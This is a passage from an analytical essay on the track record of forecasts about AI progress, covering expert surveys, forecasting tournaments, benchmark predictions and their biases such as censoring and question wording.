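The last column is based on only 41 predictions, six of them from futurists and six from "others", so the exact dates are unreliable. The differences remove one argument that AI researchers have nothing to add, but do not show that these researchers predict well.

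Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that AI experts are not good at predicting timelines. Experts still contradict one another, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. Psychologists have found that people develop good judgment on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but the arrival of human-level AI is a single event, and forecasters may never learn whether they were right. These are good reasons to distrust any one expert's date, but they don't show whether the dates are generally too early or too late.

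### Why failed forecasts are a biased sample

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest, and found that both sets clustered at similar distances into the future. They concluded that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this reasoning is flawed because a list of failures will contain too many short forecasts. If three people in 1990 had predicted human-level AI in 10, 30 and 50 years, the first two predictions would have failed by 2026, but the third could not have failed yet, however bad the reasoning behind it.

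The bias is worse for AGI than for chess. Until AGI arrives, we can identify predictions that set the date too early, but not those that set it too late. The chess record contains both kinds of error partly because the milestone has already been reached.

Predictions of early dates are also more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. The original dataset recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". Writers may also leave out their own later predictions unintentionally. Someone writing a book about life in 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may not mention it if they don't.

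Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications on AI gave no date for human-level machines. Some experts openly doubted that such machines would come soon. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky made optimistic bets about computers at a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

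Donald Michie's 1972 poll of computer scientists working in or near AI is the best check on the famous quotations. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that one respondent chose 10 years for human-level AI, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, although the poll offered no option between 20 and 50. This is far more cautious than Simon's or Minsky's predictions. But 37 of the 63 respondents picked a period that ended by about 2022 without AGI, so most of this more representative group also expected it too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the median forecast of 50 years will have been about ten years too short, which is a modest error.

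### How large a discount?

AI Impacts tried to measure the bias by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. Surveys should have less of this bias, because people can answer them without having anything exciting to say. The median dates from surveys were later than those from public statements, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate.

A second bias would affect surveys too, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* notes that AGI researchers' median dates were about two decades earlier than other AI researchers'. It treats this gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection, because AGI researchers may also know more.

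Given these estimates, it is reasonable to add a few years to a long-range public prediction, such as an AI researcher's statement that AGI is 30 years away. But AI Impacts derived the estimates from forecasts that mostly looked decades ahead, so the estimates don't justify adding ten years when someone predicts AGI in three. For short-range predictions, company leaders' recent missed dates are a better guide.

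The six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' dataset had shorter timelines than later ones. All six fell below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries. This counts against the common objection that AGI has always been twenty years away, so people who say so now must be ignoring the evidence. Predictions from before and after 2000 do look alike, but forecasters can reasonably keep the same timeline as years pass. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving each year has a median of 23 years, and still has the same median after a year without AGI.

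The long wait does count against that person, though. If the chance had really been 3% a year since Simon's 1957 talk, the chance of reaching 2026 without AGI was only 12%. At 1% a year, it was 50%. The wait therefore favors the lower rate by about four to one, which is serious evidence against the optimists of 1957. It is much weaker evidence against today's optimists, because the chance per year may have changed as computers became millions of times faster.

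AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. That seems right. The historical record strongly supports giving wide ranges, but it is only weak grounds for moving every expert's date later.

### Radiologists

Discounting every forecast by the same amount would also confuse two different errors. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

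Hinton was partly right about what software would be able to do. Within five years, it matched specialists in some studies of narrow tasks, such as spotting breast cancer on mammograms. But the conclusion he drew about jobs was wrong, because radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hospitals also need approved products and a way to handle mistakes before they can replace anyone. Cheaper scan reading may even lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis.

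Simon had separated what machines could do from whether people would have jobs in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be able to do any work but that people would still be employed. He was right about jobs but wrong about the machines, on which Hinton came closer. Hinton's miss, unlike Simon's, gives little reason to expect a working system to arrive later, but it is a reason to expect a delay between that system and its effects on employment.

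## How accurate have surveys of AI researchers been?

Surveys avoid some of the bias in famous forecasts because they include researchers who would never have volunteered a date. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It is too early to check the researchers' dates for human-level AI, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, and the predicted dates for many of these have passed. Those forecasts were fairly accurate overall, though AI has mastered language and programming sooner than the researchers expected and physical work later.

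### Who answered, and what they expected

Earlier surveys often relied on people with a special interest in AGI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 2009 poll at an AGI conference, where most of the experts expected human-level AI within the coming decades. In a later survey of several groups, the AGI researchers gave the shortest timelines. AI Impacts instead wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences, whatever their specialty. In 2016 and 2022 it used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, whose authors held similar opinions.

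| Survey | Responses | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 about 15% of the 20,000 people contacted took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys suggesting that about 10% is normal for a mailing list this long. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress. It also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

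The HLMI date barely moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. An independent survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang et al., 2022), fits this pattern. It found a 50% date of 2060 for machines that can do "every or almost every" human task. It also included some of the people who had answered in 2016. As a group, they had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Their colleagues' forecasts for several near-term milestones had meanwhile moved closer, so researchers could see AI improving without concluding that human-level machines were any nearer.

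The 13-year revision, from 2060 to 2047, suggests that researchers in 2023 thought the 2022 forecast was much too late. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice nonprofit, infers that ChatGPT surprised the researchers as much as everyone else. But they may have overreacted, so the revision doesn't show that 2047 is the better forecast. To judge accuracy, we need forecasts that have been checked against events.

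### Scoring the 2016 survey

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, compared the survey's forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks with what AI had publicly accomplished by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, so Levermore used the probabilities that respondents had given for five and a half years after the survey.

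The median respondent had given four of the tasks less than a 10% chance of being feasible by then. Twenty tasks had a chance of 10% to 49%, seven had 50% to 89%, and one had over 90%. Levermore estimated the average probability within each band and used these averages to calculate that about 9 successes were expected. He judged that 10 had occurred.

The forecasts' Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Levermore then tested whether researchers would have scored better if they had expected faster or slower progress overall. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.2 worsened the score to 0.25, and dividing by 1.2 worsened it to 0.21. A factor of 1.5 gave 0.26 or 0.27, depending on the direction.

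This is the best evidence against the popular view that AI experts always underestimate progress. If the researchers surveyed in 2016 had badly underestimated it, AI should have completed far more than 9 tasks, and shortening the predicted waits should have improved their score.

However, the evidence is weaker than the scores suggest. Someone who guessed that about 30% of the tasks would be done, but had no idea which ones, could have given each a 30% chance and scored 0.215, only slightly worse than the researchers. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, which worsened the score to 0.31. He took this as a sign that researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and his counts imply that the average shuffle would score about 0.27, so the researchers' advantage was real but smaller than his result suggested.

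His rounding also affects the test of pace. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore counted it as 10% at five and a half years, though a smooth curve would have given something in between. Many answers were exactly five years. Multiplying five by 1.2 gives six, which is past the five-and-a-half-year cutoff, so a task with a 50% chance is then counted as having a 10% chance. If AI has accomplished the task, its squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.81. Three or four such increases would be enough to move the total score from 0.19 to 0.25. Much of the penalty for longer waits may therefore result from respondents choosing round numbers.

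Judging the outcomes was also partly subjective. Levermore was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 tasks had been completed. Seven would mean that the researchers had expected slightly too much progress, and 15 that they had expected far too little. He thought his count of 10 was probably conservative, because labs don't disclose everything they can do and a task may be feasible even if no one has done it. He also scored the tasks a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Overall, the researchers probably underestimated progress slightly.

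### The same tasks in late 2026

Levermore expected the amount of data to roughly double in another few years. The next table grades the forecasts for nine of the 32 tasks. Researchers gave each of the nine a 50% chance of being feasible by a date that has now arrived. The dates come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' 2017 paper on the survey, and the grades take into account the survey's loose definition of "feasible".

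| Task | 50% date | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store worker | 2022 | Robots in 2024 demonstrations were still much slower | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not work from video or reliably beat the very best | Unclear |
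| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | OpenAI's Whisper came close to professional transcribers in 2022 | About 2 years early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | GPT-4 did so for widely spoken languages in 2023 | About on time |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote short functions from descriptions in 2021 | About 3 years early |
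| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | No general-purpose robot had shown this by the end of 2024 | Late |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 standard games in 2020 | About 5 years early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | GPT-4 earned the top grade on a US history exam that includes essays in 2023 | About 3 years early |

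Some of these grades are debatable. DeepMind made no further public attempt to beat the best StarCraft players after 2019. If it had kept trying, it might have succeeded by 2022, so the task may have been feasible by the predicted date. Lack of effort does not explain the missed laundry prediction, because several well-funded companies were trying hard to build robots that could fold laundry.

Four of the nine tasks came early, two came about on time and two came late, so a single correction for all the forecasts would make some of them worse. For example, moving every date closer would improve the forecasts for essays and Python but worsen those for laundry and LEGO. In 2023, Levermore similarly judged that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing. However, none of the three games in the table was clearly late.

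The division between cognitive and physical tasks matters because AGI is usually defined by cognitive work alone. On cognitive tasks, the 2016 respondents mostly predicted milestones too late, by a few years on forecasts of eight or ten years. HLMI also includes every physical task, so their optimism about robots may offset some of that error in the HLMI date.

The survey's respondents expected AI to achieve all nine tasks fairly soon. Some of their longer forecasts, such as the one for learning Go from as few games as a person plays, are for dates that haven't arrived yet. AI reached the mathematics milestones much earlier than they predicted.

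### How an early check can mislead

80,000 Hours says researchers' estimates have been too pessimistic about AI. Many people share this impression, partly because surprises like AlphaGo get more attention than milestones that miss their predicted dates.

Suppose researchers forecast that ten milestones will each arrive in year 10, but they arrive in years 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. Half arrive early and half late, and the average is year 10, so the forecasts have no bias as a group.

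| Year of the check | Milestones reached | Share that came early | Average error among those reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 100% | 7 years too slow |
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5 years too slow |
| 14 | 7 | 71% | 3 years too slow |
| 19 | 10 | 50% | None |

Grading only the milestones reached by year 6 cannot reveal a forecast that was too fast, because any milestone forecast for year 10 that has arrived by year 6 must have come early. The three forecasts that can be graded this way were all too slow, by an average of seven years. Someone who overlooks this limitation may conclude that experts always underestimate AI, and may even subtract seven years from the experts' date for AGI.

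Statisticians call this problem censoring. The other seven milestones will be reached later, but nobody looking in year 6 knows when. Grading only the forecasts that have already failed causes the opposite error, and it made the old predictions of human-level AI all look rash.

The solution is to include the milestones that have not arrived. In year 6, a grader should compare the number that have arrived with the number the researchers expected by then. If the researchers spread their probability for each of the ten milestones evenly over years 0 to 20, they gave each a 30% chance of arriving by year 6, so they expected three to arrive, and three did. Levermore's comparison of 9 expected with 10 observed works the same way. It includes the 22 tasks that AI had not publicly done, so it is better evidence than a long list of surprises.

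### Where the later surveys were too slow

Censoring does not explain every forecast that looks too slow. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and in 2023 they moved the date to 2025. 80,000 Hours judges that AI could maybe do this in 2023, and definitely by 2024. AI may have been able to do it even earlier, since GitHub began selling Copilot, which could write a sorting routine from a short description, in the same month that the 2022 survey opened.

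The 2016 respondents had predicted about 2024 for the same task, so the forecast got worse despite six more years of evidence. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 had moved later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

The survey's method accounts for some of this. AI Impacts kept asking about the original tasks whether or not AI had already done them, and respondents answered in years from the present. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to these answers that start at zero years, so the combined 50% date always falls after the survey. In 2016 researchers expected AI to win at poker in about 2020. The 2022 survey could only produce a date after 2022, later than the 2016 forecast, even though a program had beaten elite professionals in 2019.

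For Python, though, the 2022 respondents could have repeated the earlier date of 2024, but they chose a later one, probably because many did not know what AI could already do outside their own specialty. AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random, so a computer vision researcher might have been asked when AI would write code or fold laundry. 80,000 Hours points out that a person can publish AI papers by specializing in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field.

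Researchers partly corrected their forecasts in 2023. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11. The average date moved one year earlier, and because about 15 months had passed, the average predicted wait shrank by more than two years. The new forecasts were still too late for programming. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, but AI agents could do this by 2026.

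### How wording changes the answer

The dates that surveys produce also depend heavily on how the question is worded. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for an event to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It asked the other half how likely the event was within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. If respondents had settled views, both versions would produce the same timeline.

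The two versions give very different dates. In 2023, respondents who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040. For those who answered in probabilities, the figure was 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13-year change in the published date from 2022 to 2023. That change was still real, because even the 2023 respondents who answered in probabilities expected HLMI sooner than the 2022 respondents had as a whole.

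Answers to the 2016 survey also depended on how the question was asked. When AI Impacts asked when HLMI would become 50% likely, the median answer was 40 years, but when it asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, the median answer was only 30%. Levermore uses the first answer and so gives the survey's median as 2056, rather than 2061, the date from the combined curve. Similarly, respondents asked for a date thought an AI-written top-forty pop song would become 50% likely in 10 years, but those asked for a probability gave it a 27.5% chance within 10 years. The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks than for HLMI. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

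Levermore's score of 0.19 applies only to people who answered in years. The others gave no probability for any period shorter than ten years, so nobody could grade their forecasts properly until 2026. The group that has been tested expects HLMI sooner, which is a small reason to prefer 2040 to 2057. It is only a small reason because, as Levermore acknowledges, people who are right about tasks a few years away may not be good judges of events decades away.

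Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks changes the date even more. The gap between the two dates was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines are better at every task. But the question excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, so any respondents who were thinking of priests had overlooked the instructions.

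The forecasts for AI research itself are just as hard to reconcile. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent in 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043. Yet the median date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2028. A machine that does every task better than people can do AI research, so the date for the researcher's job should be the earlier of the two. The use of both question formats may explain part of the 15-year difference, but probably not all of it.

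Grace and colleagues tried a third approach that avoids asking for a date. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated at the same pace. The median result was 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for full automation. This estimate may be too long because it assumes a constant pace, while 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first half. But each answer covers a single area, and the last area to reach human level will take longer than the typical one.

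Researchers' task forecasts don't contradict each other by anything close to 69 years, which is a good reason to trust them more about translation or laundry than about HLMI. An estimate of their overall opinion should still include the occupation answers, even if they are inconvenient. Adamczewski combined both versions of the question from the 2023 survey and got a 20% chance of human-level machines by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

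## How accurate have superforecasters and independent forecasters been?

The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys often answered questions outside their specialty and were not rewarded for accuracy. Forecasting contests recruit people with practice at prediction, give them time to think and usually pay them for accuracy. These forecasters still underestimated progress on tests of language, mathematics and programming, and superforecasters were further off than AI specialists. On other kinds of questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and some of their errors were overestimates.

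### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. MATH, which his group had created, contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from exams at high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether AI could recognize actions in video clips and objects in pictures subtly altered to fool it. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, predicted the best scores as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

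| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

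The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software prevented them from entering very wide ranges. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026 without that restriction. They gave AI roughly a 25% chance of scoring above 50.3% by then, a level it reached four years early.

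The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google announced the winning system, Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high. Progress on a benchmark often comes in jumps, so the score on any one date is a noisy test of a forecaster. But the forecasters also underestimated progress by the next deadline, predicting 21% on MATH for June 2023 when the actual score was 69.6%.

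Steinhardt registered accurate forecasts for 2023 in July 2022, just after the first surprise. The MATH result was slightly below his median and the MMLU result somewhat above it. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters also revised their numbers, but they missed badly on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. One participant skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months before it was public.

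### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four months they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for writing persuasive explanations. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

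Three of the questions concerned MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the results AI achieved, which are shown in the next table. The experts in the table are those who specialized in AI.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio in favor of experts |
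|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Both groups gave even lower odds to AI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The experts' forecasts were defensible, since events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time and one advance, the improvement of large language models, drove all three results. The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to defend. If the three questions were independent, the results would favor the experts by about 17 to 1 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2). Because the questions overlap so much, the true ratio is somewhere between that and the 2 or 3 to 1 from a single question.

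Some of the experts' advantage may have come from keeping up with the news. In the first round, superforecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of scoring above 55% on the MATH benchmark in 2024. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they were answering, and Steinhardt suspects that more of the experts than the superforecasters had heard about it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

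Across all 38 questions, however, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

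In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. It is hard to see how someone in 2022 could have known which questions to trust the specialists on.

Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate, but their accuracy was rather low. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to do perhaps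 slightly better than predicting no change but not enough to beat extending the trend.

This makes the overall scores a limited measure of skill at forecasting AI. A forecaster who always predicted no change would do well on questions about nuclear weapons use but badly on the MATH benchmark, and could earn a good overall score despite forecasting AI poorly. The benchmark questions are more relevant to AGI, but there are far fewer of them.

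### Does short-range accuracy go with any view of the long run?

The tournament's organizers had hoped to use accuracy on the near-term questions to judge whose long-term views to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who thought AI might well cause a catastrophe were about as accurate as people who thought the idea far-fetched.

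This result gives neither side of the AI risk debate grounds to dismiss the other as poor forecasters, as both have at times done. Epoch AI's comparison of people with early and late AGI dates, mentioned earlier, had the same result. But the tournament compared accuracy with views about catastrophe, not views about when AGI will arrive, and a person can expect AGI in 2030 and think it will be safe. Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so a link between accuracy on AI and views about AI could easily have gone unnoticed.

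The superforecasters' long-range answers were also shaky. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports that their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, while the AI experts' was 2046. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to catch it out, answer expert questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Yet in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor or to transform the world as much as that would.

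Those two answers could be consistent, because the second definition is much more demanding. Another pair of answers was inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 when the question called this "transformative AI", but a 3% chance of the same growth before 2100 when the question didn't mention AI. The chance can't be lower for 2100, because that period includes all the years before 2070. The AI experts' answers were even more inconsistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

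One AGI question from the tournament, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will have an answer fairly soon. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, that will be only weak evidence that the superforecasters were right about AI, because the experts also thought this outcome was likely, giving it 91% to the superforecasters' 99%.

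Metaculus forecasts for MATH and MMLU were more accurate than those of several teams that had defended their late dates by citing what they saw as an optimistic bias on Metaculus. These teams had also cited the poor record of earlier AGI predictions, such as Ray Kurzweil's, and they were right that many early predictions had failed.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its current project, LEAP, in November 2025 with *Introducing LEAP*. Every month for three years, the project asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions about AI, many of which have deadlines within a year or two. Repeating the survey lets the organizers see how the same people change their minds.

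In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive, using the demanding definition given earlier. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Superforecasters expected AGI later than experts in 2022 but slightly earlier in 2026. Their median was 2060 in 2022, for a system that had to pass four tests, and 2047 in 2026, for one that outperforms most top professionals, which suggests their views moved a long way. But the people and the questions differed, so the gap doesn't show that forecasters revised their estimates by 13 years. Forecasting Research Institute staff were able to compare ratings from the same 264 experts and superforecasters, who rated AI's likely impact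 by 2040 in mid-2025 and again nine months later. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9 and the experts' from 7.9 to 8.1.

Respondents to the same survey forecast the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. That exceeded the public's forecast and almost reached the other two, with more than seven months left in 2026.

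The experts' longer forecasts on this measure are odd because they imply a sharp slowdown that nothing in the trend had suggested. The experts expected the time horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours within about eight months, but then to take until 2030 to reach 8 hours. Each step is a little more than one doubling. The superforecasters expected it to reach 8 hours in 2028, and the public in 2037. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no individual expert predicted such a sharp slowdown.

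Experts made a larger error on a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025 their median forecast was that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years earlier than forecast. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved one each but three different problems in total, so the percentages exaggerate the advance.

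Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panelist, compares LEAP's groups on several questions of this kind in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off and that experts did somewhat better. Todd predicted faster progress than most. His forecast of a 6-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked about right in October, but he also badly underestimated progress in programming and mathematics.

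### The disputed scenario question

Some of LEAP's numbers don't mean what they first seemed to. Its first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked which would fit best. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute initially announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

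A critic noticed that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario when they looked back in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The two can be very different. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, and would be so unmistakable that every panelist would choose it. Her best guess for its share of the votes is 100%, even though she thinks it has a 60% chance of happening.

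One of the study's co-authors at first defended the original wording, but a blogger called titotal persuaded the institute that it was an error. The institute had changed it by 2 December 2025, a few days before titotal published a detailed analysis. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. That is still a sign that experts took rapid progress seriously, but nobody can convert it into a probability without knowing how sure they were of the vote.

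The critic also objected that even the "slow" scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. No scenario described less progress than that. The author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both points are fair, but starting the list with so much progress may still have nudged panelists' expectations upward.

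LEAP still uses the scenarios, but it avoids the first problem by asking panelists to assume that one has come true and forecast its effects. In May and June 2026, for example, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The published highlights of that survey and the next, which ended in July, include no new date for AGI.

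### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 report on AI timelines, is unusual in having graded her own published short-range forecasts. In December 2024 she answered a survey by Sage, a group that builds forecasting tools, about what would happen by the end of 2025. Contrary to the usual pattern, she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and greatly underestimated revenue.

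Cotra predicted that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $17 billion a year, measured as December's revenue times 12. It reached $30.5 billion. Part of this error may come from the 2024 figure she started with. Sage had told respondents that it was about $4.5 billion, and she applied a growth rate to that number. A friend of hers thought the 2024 figure was more like $6.4 billion. The same growth rate applied to that number gives about $24 billion, which would remove roughly half of the error.

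In January 2026 Cotra chose ten tasks that AI could not yet do. She estimated about an 80% chance that AI would do each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. When she checked in mid-August, AI had clearly done two of the ten. It had played a Pokémon game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple story-based video game from a one-paragraph prompt. She was unsure whether it could write a publishable mathematics paper, because AI systems had proved new theorems but might not explain them well enough.

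Cotra had thought AI would probably be able to organize a child's birthday party, but in August she couldn't tell whether it could. She had thought it unlikely that AI would be able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, and it was nowhere near doing so. She attributed this to a lack of reliability and judgment, and said she would have heard if anyone had managed it with AI.

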